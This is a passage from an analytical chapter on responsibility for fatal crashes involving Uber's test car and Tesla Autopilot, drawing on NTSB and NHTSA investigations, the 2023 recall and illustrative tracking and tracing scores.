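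The argument is stronger for Tempe than one might expect. The software discarded the woman's earlier positions because of a design rule, not a labelling mistake. Uber trained its operators to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, so such crossings were foreseeable, and someone was clearly responsible for predicting the paths of people who made them.

The operator's inattention is a stronger objection, because an engineer could say that the company had promised a trained person with a foot over the brake. That defence depends on whether the engineer should have foreseen that the person might not be watching. The managers had less excuse, because they had caught 18 operators using phones and had chosen to send the car out with one person in it. A negligence case against a manager therefore looks more promising than one against a programmer, though either would require identifying an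 individual in an organisation that had never made clear who was responsible for safety.

The chapter also proposes turning the tracing condition into a legal test, which would require identifying someone who could foresee the risk. This keeps tracing's requirement of understanding but drops its requirement of accepting responsibility. The change matters in practice under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law, which treats a person as reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial risk and negligent if he should have been aware of it but was not. An Uber engineer who never considered what would happen to a misclassified pedestrian would score badly on tracing for lack of understanding, and might be guilty of negligence for the same reason.

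## Williston, 2016, and Delray Beach, 2019: two Teslas and two crossing trucks

Uber gave its safety operator training and rules, while a Tesla driver has an owner's manual, messages on a screen and whatever limits the software sets. Those limits are the main issue in the two Florida crashes. In each, a Tesla on Autopilot hit the side of a truck crossing a highway, and the system was not designed to handle crossing traffic.

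### Williston, 7 May 2016

The driver was heading east on US Highway 27A on a Saturday afternoon, from a job in Cedar Key towards another in North Carolina. The highway there has two lanes each way, a wide grass median and junctions with local roads. The road was dry and the sun was high behind him. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone and passed underneath, which tore off the roof.

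The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the 41-minute trip from the car's data. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and in that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 per cent of the time. The longest stretch without detecting them was nearly six minutes. Seven times the car displayed a message telling him to hold the wheel, and six times it went on to sound a chime, but it never reached the second, louder chime. Force on a steering wheel is weak evidence of where a driver is looking, but he also made no other input after raising the set speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. Neither he nor the car braked or steered away.

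The road comes over a crest 1,132 feet before the junction, so with the Tesla travelling at 74 mph, the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. A witness saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began to turn, so the truck was a danger for only part of that time. Even so, the NTSB concluded that either driver had time to prevent the crash.

Investigators could not establish why the Tesla driver was inattentive. They found no evidence that he was using a phone or computer, although his phone and one laptop were too damaged to examine conclusively. The truck driver refused to be interviewed. He had used marijuana at some point before the crash, but the NTSB could not determine whether it had impaired him. The Florida Highway Patrol cited him for failing to yield.

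The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that the automation's design contributed to this overreliance by letting him disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

### Why the car did not brake for the truck

The car would brake by itself only if its camera and radar agreed, and neither was well suited to detecting the side of a trailer. NHTSA (2017) explained that the camera's software classified vehicles by comparing them with a large collection of rear-end images. The radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. Making either sensor more sensitive would have increased the risk of braking for no reason, which also worried Uber's engineers.

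Other manufacturers had the same difficulty. Researchers working for NHTSA had reported in 2011 that automatic braking systems usually recognise a crossing vehicle very late or not at all because it is in view so briefly, and they did not expect a solution soon. After Williston, NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers, and none said that its systems up to the 2016 model year were designed to brake for crossing traffic.

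The evidence is less direct for the Delray Beach car, a 2018 model. The NTSB wrote in 2017 that the partial automation then available could not reliably respond to crossing vehicles. In November 2019, eight months after the Delray Beach crash, NHTSA was still asking for comments on draft research tests for such situations. A federal standard will require automatic emergency braking on most new cars from September 2029. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), however, the standard's tests with other vehicles are all based on rear-end collisions. A car could therefore pass them and still fail to brake for the side of a truck.

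The NTSB saw some promise in radio links that let vehicles report their position and speed to each other. One simulation study it cites estimated that an intersection system of this type could prevent 19 to 35 per cent of crashes between vehicles on straight crossing paths, if both vehicles had it.

### Why Autopilot was available on that road

Autopilot could not deal with crossing traffic, so the obvious precaution was to keep it off roads with crossing traffic. The restriction to suitable roads was what the NTSB calls a soft constraint, which is an instruction to the driver, rather than a hard constraint, which the software enforces.

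Tesla already had a way to identify unsuitable roads, but used it to cap the car's speed rather than to make Autopilot unavailable. Earlier in the trip, the driver had used Autopilot on State Road 24, an undivided two-lane road. Tesla's system classed that road as "non-preferred" and limited the car to 5 mph above the speed limit. It classed US-27A as "preferred" and would have allowed up to 90 mph.

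The written instructions were less clear than the NTSB's account suggests. According to the NTSB, Tesla advised drivers to use Autopilot only on limited-access roads, which traffic can join and leave only by ramps. One passage in the manual describes Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, as intended for such roads. But a passage on the previous page says it is for "highways and limited-access roads", which could include a highway with junctions. Tesla told NHTSA that Autosteer was designed for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings, and the crash site had a divider. The car also classified the road as suitable for high speeds.

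A careful reader of the manual might therefore have thought Autopilot was acceptable at the crash site, but could hardly have thought so on State Road 24 or on the undivided stretch of US-27A where the driver switched Autosteer back on about six minutes before he died. The NTSB's finding that he used the system on unsuitable roads is sound for the trip as a whole, but the final mile supports it less strongly than the earlier stretches do.

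### Tesla's defence and NHTSA's first investigation

Tesla had repeatedly told drivers to keep watching the road. Its manual instructed them to keep their attention on the road and their hands on the wheel at all times, and the ten pages on driver assistance contained 16 warnings. Drivers had to accept a user agreement before first enabling Autosteer, and each time they switched it on, a message reminded them to hold the wheel and be ready to take over. On this view, the system worked as Tesla had described, but the driver didn't keep to what he had agreed.

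NHTSA largely accepted this. It opened an investigation of nearly 44,000 cars in June 2016 and closed it in January 2017 without identifying a defect in Autopilot or the automatic braking. The agency had ordered Tesla to explain what misuse it had considered, and found that the company's engineers had thought about drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or used Autopilot on the wrong roads, and had built and tested countermeasures. NHTSA judged that these appeared to deal with any unreasonable risk.

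It also calculated that the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed fell by almost 40 per cent after Tesla installed Autosteer. This is weak evidence that Autopilot itself reduced crashes, because the figure includes miles driven with Autopilot off.

Tesla also changed the system before either agency had finished its investigation. An update in September 2016 revised the timing of the alerts and disabled Autosteer after three warnings, for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Under that rule, the Williston driver, who had let six messages continue until a chime sounded, might well have lost Autosteer before reaching the junction. But the update still allowed drivers to use Autosteer on any road with adequate lane markings.

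NHTSA stated that closing the investigation was not a finding that no defect existed. It described a distraction of more than seven seconds as "uncommon, but foreseeable", and under American case law a risk from foreseeable misuse can count as a defect. NHTSA also wrote that manufacturers must design for inattentive drivers, because many people do not read manuals, and that Tesla's information on limitations was perhaps not as specific as it could have been. By comparison, BMW's manual told drivers that its cruise control did not slow down for cross traffic.

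The two agencies agreed on nearly all the facts. NHTSA was deciding whether the risk was unreasonable enough to justify a recall, while the NTSB was asking what had contributed to a death, so a design could not warrant a recall and still be part of the NTSB's probable cause. After Tesla's 2023 recall, NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings had been insufficient in certain circumstances for a system that needs constant supervision.

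### The 2017 recommendations and the first replies

The NTSB made seven new recommendations in September 2017. Three concerned how to keep Autopilot and similar systems within their operational design domain:

- Manufacturers should build in safeguards that limit the systems to the conditions they were designed for (H-17-41).
- NHTSA should develop a method to verify that they had done so (H-17-38).
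- Two trade associations should tell their members why this matters (H-17-43).

A fourth recommendation was for manufacturers to develop better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged. The other three were for the Department of Transportation and NHTSA to define what data automated cars must record and report, because investigators had needed Tesla's own software to read the car's data.

The NTSB's recommendations to manufacturers went to Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo. All but Tesla replied with what they planned to do. Tesla had not officially responded by October 2021, according to a letter from the NTSB's chair reported in Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* notes that the NTSB has no regulatory power and can only make recommendations.

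NHTSA does have such power. In February 2018, about thirteen months before the second crash, it told the NTSB that it had no current plans to develop the verification method (NHTSA, 2018). It pointed to voluntary guidance, written mainly for more highly automated vehicles, and said it would act if it found a trend of safety defects. It asked the NTSB to close the recommendation as acceptably answered.

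### Delray Beach, 1 March 2019

At 6:17 a.m., a Tesla Model 3 was travelling south in the right-hand lane of US Highway 441. A truck driver was leaving a farm by a private driveway, intending to cross the southbound lanes and turn left. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the truck slowed at the stop sign but did not stop. It crossed in front of the Tesla at about 11 mph. The Tesla was travelling at 69 mph, and its driver neither braked nor steered away. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint, lost its roof as it passed underneath, and coasted another 1,680 feet. The Tesla driver died, and the truck driver was unhurt.

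This driver probably had less warning than the one at Williston. If the truck was about as long as the Williston truck and moved at a steady speed, its front entered the Tesla's lane roughly three seconds before the impact. A driver who reacted only then would have had trouble stopping from 69 mph. But an attentive driver might have started to slow down earlier, on seeing the truck roll through the stop sign.

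The probable cause statement for Delray Beach begins almost exactly as the 2017 statement for Williston did, with the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. But in the Williston statement, the NTSB said that the automation's design contributed to the driver's overreliance, and it did not name Tesla. In the Delray Beach statement, it said that the design of Tesla's system contributed to the crash itself, as did the company's failure to limit the system to the conditions for which it was designed. It also cited NHTSA's failure to develop a method of verifying such limits. In effect, the NTSB was citing Tesla and NHTSA for not carrying out two earlier recommendations.

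### Where the recommendations stand in 2026

NHTSA explained its position more fully in June 2020, after the second crash, calling a verification method complex, resource-intensive and potentially impractical (NHTSA, 2020). Operating conditions include road type, speed, weather, light and traffic, and systems differ greatly and can change with each software update. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be objective and practicable. NHTSA also argued that a car that works only on mapped roads would be hard to test on a track. Its main argument was that partial automation relies on an attentive driver to manage the operating conditions.

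These are real obstacles to a single test for every condition, but they are much weaker reasons for doing nothing about road type. Tesla's speed caps showed that cars could already identify the road they were on. An inspector could check a road restriction without a test track, by trying to switch the system on where it should be blocked. The appeal to the attentive driver assumes that drivers will pay attention, which both crashes had called into question.

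NTSB (2021) again asked NHTSA for better oversight of systems that can operate outside their design domain, in comments on a proposed framework for automated driving. The NTSB's chair wrote to Tesla the same year about the unanswered recommendations.

In letters in April 2026, NTSB (2026) announced that it had closed the three recommendations on data as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded" and asked NHTSA for new recording rules instead. The status of the two main recommendations on road limits is less certain. The NTSB's web page *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives a closing date of September 2024 for the one to the trade associations but none for those to manufacturers and NHTSA. This is only weak evidence that they are still open, because the page also gives no closing date for the data recommendations, which the NTSB has closed.

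The April letters also ask the Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what a system can do. They do not mention restricting partial automation by road type. The NTSB's accompanying report still describes an overall lack of federal guidelines on how manufacturers should implement these systems.

### Tracking in the two crashes

The grades below, like the tracing scores after them, are worked illustrations that apply the common scoring sheet.

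| Reason, stated as a fact | Whose reason | Williston | Delray Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's route continues along the highway | Driver | Met | Met |
| The road has a speed limit | Road authority | Partly met | Not graded |
| Vehicles cross this road | All road users, Tesla, NHTSA | Unmet | Unmet |
| The driver has stopped supervising | Driver, Tesla, other road users | Partly met | Unmet or partly met |
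| A truck is crossing the car's lane | Both drivers, Tesla, NHTSA | Unmet | Unmet |
| A driver has already died in this way | Later drivers, Tesla, NHTSA | – | Partly met |

At Williston, the speed limit is graded "partly met" because the software held the car close to the limit on State Road 24 but would have allowed up to 25 mph over it on US-27A. The NTSB's summary of the Delray Beach crash gives the car's speed but not the limit, so that cell has no grade. The summary also doesn't list any warnings the car gave, which leaves two possible grades for the driver's lack of supervision. The Williston car did respond to hands-off driving, but each brief touch of the wheel let the driver go hands-off for several more minutes.

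The most useful row is "Vehicles cross this road". Calvert and colleagues gave the Williston crash a single "no" for tracking, which concerns the emergency that lasted a few seconds. But the junctions were a reason to keep Autopilot off for the entire stretch, whether or not a truck appeared. Even without better sensors, the driver could have left Autopilot off, and Tesla could have made it unavailable there.

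The truck drivers receive no scores, although the NTSB names them first in both probable causes. The system being examined consists of the Tesla, its driver and the people who design and regulate it. As with the pedestrian in Tempe, the scores do not depend on how the truck came to be in the lane, so they cannot reflect the failure that started each crash.

### Tracing, and whether it registers learning

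The aspects are again operational control (A), involvement (B), understanding and use (C) and awareness of responsibility (D).

| Crash | Agent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | Software | 5 | – | – | – |
| | Driver | 1–2 | 3–4 | 1–3 | 3–4 |
| | Tesla's designers | 0 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| | NHTSA | 0 | 0–1 | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| Delray Beach | Software | 5 | – | – | – |
| | Driver | 1–2 | 2–4 | 1–4 | 0–5 |
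| | Tesla's designers | 0 | 2–3 | 5 | 2–4 |
| | NHTSA | 0 | 0–1 | 3–4 | 1–4 |

The Williston driver scores 1 to 3 on C. The low end is 1 because the NTSB found that his pattern of use showed a lack of understanding of the system's limits. The manual and on-screen messages support a high end of 3, but no more, because neither included a plain warning that the car might not brake for a crossing truck. On D, the user agreement and repeated reminders support a score of at least 3. Less is known about the Delray Beach driver, so his ranges are wider, and he gets 0 to 5 on D under the sheet's rule for missing evidence.

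Tesla's designers score high on C even for the first crash, because they had considered inattention and unsuitable roads before releasing Autopilot and could have changed where it worked. Their countermeasures against misuse support a 2 on D, but they left the choice of road to the driver, which keeps the high score at 3. NHTSA knew from its own research that automatic braking did not handle crossing vehicles, but it had no performance standard for partial automation and did not approve cars before sale.

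For Williston, the pooled score is 3 to 4 and the single-person score is 2 to 3. For Delray Beach, both are 2 to 4. The pooled range starts lower for Delray Beach only because so little is known about the Tesla driver in that crash.

None of Tesla's or NHTSA's scores is lower for Delray Beach than for Williston, and several are higher. One might have expected lower scores, because by March 2019 a driver had already died in the same way, two federal agencies had investigated, and the NTSB had told both Tesla and NHTSA what to change.

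Delray Beach scores higher on tracing because the first crash left Tesla's designers and NHTSA better informed about the system and better placed to answer for it. Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's commander with the unlawful weapon, a company that leaves a known hazard in place can satisfy tracing and still be culpable, and it is easier to hold responsible than one that never noticed the hazard. The higher scores therefore indicate a smaller responsibility gap and do not mean that Tesla or NHTSA acted well.

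Someone could still argue for a lower score on D if tracing requires people to accept responsibility, not just to be able to understand it. Ignoring a safety recommendation would then look like a refusal to accept responsibility. This argument has some force against Tesla, but an unanswered letter is weak evidence of what a company's designers accept, and Tesla had changed its warnings a year before the NTSB made its recommendations. NHTSA did answer, acknowledging a duty to act on defects but disagreeing about whether that duty included checking road limits. The low scores on D therefore stay the same, and the high scores rise because Tesla and NHTSA had both received explicit notice.

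The failure to learn appears under tracking instead, in the last row of the first table. An earlier death is a reason to change a design, and Tesla responded by making the warnings stricter but left Autopilot available on the same kind of road. NHTSA investigated and then declined to develop the verification method. "Partly met" seems right for a response that was real but too weak. However, the row is included only because the two crashes are scored together. An analyst who scored Delray Beach without knowing about Williston would leave it out, and no one could tell from the tracing scores that it was missing.

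## Mountain View, 2018: a Tesla that steered into a highway barrier

In both Florida crashes, Autopilot stayed in its lane and did not stop for a truck. In Mountain View, it steered out of its lane towards a concrete barrier and sped up. The driver's family said he had told them that the car often veered this way at the same place.

### How the car left its lane

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old Apple engineer was travelling south on US Highway 101 to work in his Tesla Model X. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, he was in the second lane from the left, a carpool lane that continues along the highway. The lane to his left was an exit to State Route 85. A paved area called a gore, which traffic may not enter, separated the two lanes and ended at a concrete median barrier.

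Autopilot had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes. The driver had set it to 75 mph in a 65 mph zone. The timeline below combines NTSB data from CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today's ADAS Systems* (2020) with lane-detection details from Wagman's *Tesla crash* (2020).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | 64–66 | Followed another vehicle about 83 feet ahead |
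| 5.9 | – | Steered left towards the gore, 560 feet from the barrier |
| About 5 | – | Lost its lane lines and began following lines to the left |
| 3.9 | 61.9 | Stopped detecting a vehicle ahead and began to accelerate, 375 feet from the barrier |
| About 3.5 | – | Detected a clear line on its right and was nearly centred in the gore |
| 0 | 70.8 | Hit the crash cushion at the end of the barrier |

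NTSB staff could not establish exactly why the car steered left. They suspected a combination of faded lane lines, bright sunshine and the position of the vehicle ahead. Once the car was in the gore, the software followed the painted lines on either side as if they marked a lane. No vehicle was in front of the Tesla, so the cruise control accelerated towards the set speed. The car gained 9 mph, which increased its kinetic energy by about 31 per cent.

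The car gave no collision warning and did not brake, and the driver neither braked nor steered. By simple arithmetic, a driver who noticed the acceleration and took 1.5 seconds to react could still have stopped in time by braking at about 6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking but possible on a dry road. Steering back into the lane when the car first turned would have been easier.

### Hands, phone and crash cushion

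Wagman (2020) reported in *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* that, during the last stretch on Autopilot, the car detected no force on the steering wheel for 34.4 per cent of the time, about six and a half minutes in total. The car gave two visual alerts and one chime, all well before the crash. It detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds.

The evidence about the driver's phone is less direct than the probable cause might suggest. Apple owned the phone and helped the investigators recover its detailed logs. They show that a strategy game was open during the trip, but TweakTown's *Tesla owner who died in horrific car crash was playing mobile games* reports that the last entry about the game came 17 minutes before the crash. The NTSB noted that most people play this game with both hands on the phone. It also acknowledged that the logs could not show whether the driver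 was holding the phone or how actively he was playing, Shepardson (2020) reports in *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems*.

The steering data also make it unlikely that he played continuously with both hands, because the car detected force on the wheel for nearly two thirds of the last 19 minutes. He may have played on and off, or rested a hand or knee on the wheel. His failure to react in the last six seconds is better evidence of distraction, although daydreaming could also explain it.

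The barrier had a crash cushion, or attenuator, designed to absorb an impact by collapsing like a telescope. A Toyota Prius had wrecked it 11 days earlier, as Palo Alto Online (2020) reported, and nobody had replaced it. The Almanac reported that the Tesla's driver would probably have survived if a working cushion had been in place.

### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, and the driver not responding because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on the automation. It named one contributing factor to the crash itself, the car's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement", which it said made it easier for him to become complacent and inattentive.

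The NTSB treated the damaged crash cushion separately, as contributing to the severity of the driver's injuries. The California Highway Patrol had failed to report the damage, and the state's transport department, Caltrans, had systemic problems making such repairs promptly.

The automation has a larger part in this wording than in the findings on the Florida crashes, where the probable cause began with a truck driver's failure to yield. Here no other road user had done anything wrong, and the software made the dangerous manoeuvre.

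In April 2018, the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the investigation because the company had published information about the crash before investigators had checked it.

### Tracking, function by function

A single tracking verdict would hide that parts of Autopilot worked as intended. The grades below and the tracing scores further on are worked illustrations using the common scoring sheet.

| Function | Reason, stated as a fact | Whose reason | Grade |
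|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | The driver's lane continues past the gore | Driver, Caltrans | Unmet |
| Speed control | A slower vehicle is ahead | Driver, people in that vehicle | Met |
| Speed control | The driver has chosen 75 mph | Driver | Met |
| Speed control | The speed limit is 65 mph | Road authority | Unmet |
| Speed control | The car has left its lane | Driver, Tesla, other road users | Unmet |
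| Collision avoidance | A barrier is in the car's path | Driver, Tesla, other road users | Unmet |
| Driver monitoring | The driver has stopped supervising | Driver, Tesla, other road users | Partly met |
| Crash cushion | A vehicle may hit the end of the barrier | All road users, Caltrans | Unmet |

The lane-keeping system failed in a similar way to the image classifier that detected snow instead of wolves. Painted lines usually mark a lane, so software that follows them usually stays in one. At the gore, the lines marked an area that cars should keep out of, and following them accurately took the car towards the barrier.

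The cruise control tracked the driver's most immediate reasons almost perfectly. It kept its distance from the vehicle ahead and, once there was none to follow, returned to the speed he had chosen. Returning to that speed was dangerous only because the car had left its lane. An engineer testing the cruise control alone might have found no fault.

The collision avoidance system should have been the backup for both. The NTSB listed the limitations of these systems among the safety issues in this crash, and Tesla later added a function that warns the driver and brakes when the car nears the end of its drivable space. Wagman notes that the function is meant mainly to alert the driver and soften an impact, not to prevent every crash at highway speed.

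The cushion is in the table because the tracing scores cannot register the loss of a backup.

This is also the only one of the crashes with a record of the same car making a similar error at the same place on another day. Investigators examined 15 days of earlier data and found that on 27 February, at about 9:31 a.m., Autopilot had turned the wheel 6 degrees towards the gore. The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel, and two seconds later the wheel turned 1.3 degrees back. According to Shepardson, the car's data show that the driver had corrected Autopilot there before.

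A test of tracking needs this kind of comparison. The software made a similar error on both mornings, but the system as a whole kept to the lane in February and failed to in March. The known difference is what the driver did. Although the February error may have been milder, the comparison suggests that lane keeping at this place depended on the driver, so the "unmet" grade is based on more than the March crash alone.

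### A driver who knew about the fault

The family said that the car had veered towards the gore many times and that the driver had complained about it to his wife and brother. Their lawyer, who was suing Tesla, repeated this to investigators. The investigators' review of the data found one similar incident, which confirms the problem but not that it happened many times.

It is also unclear whether Tesla knew. Two weeks before the crash, the driver took the car to a service centre because a navigation fault was interfering with the cruise control. The adviser could not reproduce the fault and did not remember the driver mentioning the gore.

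Aspect C covers both understanding the system and being able to act on that understanding in time, and this driver may have had the first without the second. Unlike the Williston driver, he knew a specific limit of Autopilot and where he would encounter it, so he would score 4 or 5 on understanding alone. He had shown that he could correct the error, which supports a 4 for ability, but on the day of the crash he did nothing, which supports a 1.

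The NTSB attributed the driver's reliance on the system, at a place where he knew it went wrong, to complacency and overreliance. Complacency explains his inattention over 19 mostly uneventful minutes quite well. It explains the last six seconds less well, because automation complacency develops when a system usually works, and his family said this one often failed there.

*Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, a Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF) critique of the NTSB report, offers a version that avoids this difficulty. It argues that the driver trusted the system too much because he was familiar with it. Every earlier error had ended without a collision, so he may have learned from each one that the problem was manageable. The institute therefore disputes the NTSB's conclusion that familiarity with the vehicle played no part. The same objection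 applies to the NTSB's similar finding about the operator in Tempe.

Habit is another possibility. He drove this route to work regularly and may have come to correct the steering without much thought. Such a habit needs a cue, such as seeing the junction or feeling the wheel turn, and he would have missed both if he was looking at a phone with his hands off the wheel.

The simplest explanation may be that he did not realise he had reached the gore, so knowing it was dangerous did not help him. This would require only that he had lost track of the road beforehand, not that he trusted Autopilot at the gore. But he might also have believed that the fault had gone away, and there is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

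The institute also questions the word "distraction" and prefers "inattention". It argues that a person can be distracted only from something he is doing, and a driver who has handed the driving to the car may have already stopped doing it. The distinction is useful because locking the phone would help a distracted driver more than one who has stopped supervising altogether. But supervising the car was still the driver's task, and NHTSA's definition of distraction, which the institute quotes, covers turning from a safety-critical activity to a competing one.

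Its case for mandatory training is weaker here than at Williston, where training might have helped the driver, because the Mountain View driver already knew the most important thing a course could have taught him about that stretch of road.

### The tracing scores

| Agent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 | – | – | – |
| Driver | 1–2 | 3–4 | 1–4 | 3–4 |
| Tesla's designers | 0 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 2–4 |
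| NHTSA | 0 | 0–1 | 2–3 | 1–4 |

The software scores 5 on operational control because it was steering and setting the speed throughout. The driver scores at least 3 on D because he had treated correcting the car as his own job. He scores below 5 because he was apparently using his phone.

Tesla's designers could change how the car detected lanes, and did so after the crash. They could also have learned from a similar crash in September 2017, when a Model S on Autopilot hit a lane divider in Hayward, California (IIHS, *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation*). That supports a 5 on C, while the lack of evidence that they had understood the problem supports a 3. Their range on D is the same as for Delray Beach, because the NTSB had already asked Tesla in 2017 to improve its driver monitoring.

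The pooled score is 3 to 4 and the single-person score is 2 to 4. As in Tempe, counting knowledge alone under aspect C would raise the driver's own result to 3 to 4. One could accept that result and trace responsibility back to his decision to use Autopilot, and perhaps a phone, on a stretch he knew to be dangerous, much as one would with a drunk driver. But this addresses only who could be held responsible, and does not make him the reliable backup that Tesla's design needed.

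### Apple's phone policy

Apple employed the driver, owned the phone and had no policy against using a phone while driving. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, listed the lack of a policy among the failures that led to the death. The NTSB recommended that Apple ban staff from using such devices while driving, except in emergencies, if they were in a company vehicle, using a company phone or communicating about work. It also asked Apple and other device manufacturers to develop a function that disables distracting features while a vehicle is moving.

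Apple is far from the steering wheel on the proximity scale, and the NTSB seems right not to have included it in the probable cause or contributing factors. Uber's ban had not kept its operators off their phones, so a written rule at Apple might have made little difference to an employee alone in his own car. A lock on the phone itself would have been harder to ignore. The scores above omit Apple and the California agencies because these organizations could do little about how Autopilot drove. Each would score 0 or 1 on C, which could not change either result.

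As the family's lawsuit approached trial in 2024, Tesla relied on technical support from Apple to argue that the driver had been playing a game, Graf (2024) reported.

### Why force on the steering wheel is a weak measure of attention

Tesla's system inferred attention from torque, the turning force a driver's hands apply to the wheel. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone, or watch the road closely while holding the wheel too lightly for the sensor to detect. Drivers can also deliberately trigger the sensor with small movements.

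The system was also slow to alert the driver. According to the institute, the car allowed three minutes without torque on the wheel before an alert, enough time to travel more than three miles at 65 mph. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about six seconds when he hit the barrier, so by this measure he was behaving normally. His record was much better than the Williston driver's, yet neither man responded to the danger ahead.

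The NTSB concluded that the timing of the alerts was insufficient to get the driver's attention. It calls steering wheel monitoring in general an inadequate way to ensure that drivers stay engaged, and notes that no performance standards exist for driver monitoring. After this crash, it called for such standards and asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits and foreseeable misuse posed an unreasonable risk. The NTSB was still asking for better monitoring in 2026, after two fatal crashes involving Ford's system.

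Tesla shortened the intervals later in 2018, so that the alert came after 60 seconds without hands on the wheel at 25 mph and after 10 seconds at 90 mph. Even 10 seconds would have been too long in Mountain View. The update also included a faster alert, more relevant to this crash, for when the car had no valid lane line and no vehicle to follow, or detected an unusual line. Judging by the timeline, this alert might have sounded about four seconds before the impact.

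### NHTSA's second investigation and the 2023 recall

NHTSA's investigation of Teslas hitting emergency vehicles grew into a general review of how Autopilot kept drivers engaged. By the time it closed in April 2024, the agency had examined 956 crashes and found 467 relevant. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 frontal crashes in which investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for ten or more in 19 of those 59. Across 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's monitoring criteria.

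Like NHTSA's 2022 figures, these cover only crashes. The agency also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla receives data mainly from crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to police. But the larger sample supports NHTSA's earlier conclusion about the monitoring, and that is enough to discredit the monitoring as a safeguard.

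NHTSA found Tesla unusual among manufacturers in combining weak monitoring with a system that drove so confidently. Autosteer resisted and then switched off when a driver turned the wheel against it, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. Tesla drivers therefore had to apply enough force to the wheel to show they were there, but not so much that they switched Autosteer off. In 111 of the relevant crashes, drivers appeared to have switched it off by accident while the cruise control stayed on.

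NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and identifies at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. The Mountain View driver also misused the system in a foreseeable way, but he knew its limits, at least at the gore.

On 12 December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot in the United States, about 2 million of them. It installed a software update with five parts:

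- an optional setting under which overriding the steering also switches off the cruise control
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger and higher alerts on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y

### The inquiry into the remedy

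NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall on the day it closed the investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites both crashes in updated cars and the agency's preliminary tests. The agency's letter to Tesla the following month, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists 20 such crashes, nine of them frontal. When testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when warnings began between the old and new software. Drivers could also turn the first setting on or off, even while driving.

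The letter does not relate the twenty crashes to the miles driven, so they are little help in judging whether the update worked. The test result is more troubling because it concerns the function the recall was meant to improve, though only with the camera covered. Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy".

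By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure how well the update works. The status of the inquiry is less clear. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes two other NHTSA investigations, both into Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system, but does not mention this one.

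Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transport secretary in September 2026, citing an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. Among other things, he asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera obstructed. The agency's testers had begun doing so more than two years earlier.

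## Later fatal crashes and a jury's division of fault

The software scored 5 on operational control in Tempe, Williston, Delray Beach and Mountain View because investigators had established that it was driving. Early reports of a crash in Spring, Texas, were wrong about whether the software was driving. On 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road there, hit a tree and caught fire, and both men inside died. Neither was in the driver's seat when help arrived. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *NTSB finds no evidence Autopilot was active in fatal Texas crash*, local authorities said they were "100% certain" nobody had been sitting there, and many headlines blamed Tesla's software.

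### Spring: a crash without automation

The NTSB corrected this account in stages. On 10 May, NTSB (2021) reported that investigators testing a similar car on that stretch of road could engage the cruise control but not Autosteer. In October, NTSB (2021) added that both front seats were occupied when the car crashed. The final report, released in February 2023, found that the driver had apparently moved to the back after the impact, which explained the empty seat (Fortune, 2023).

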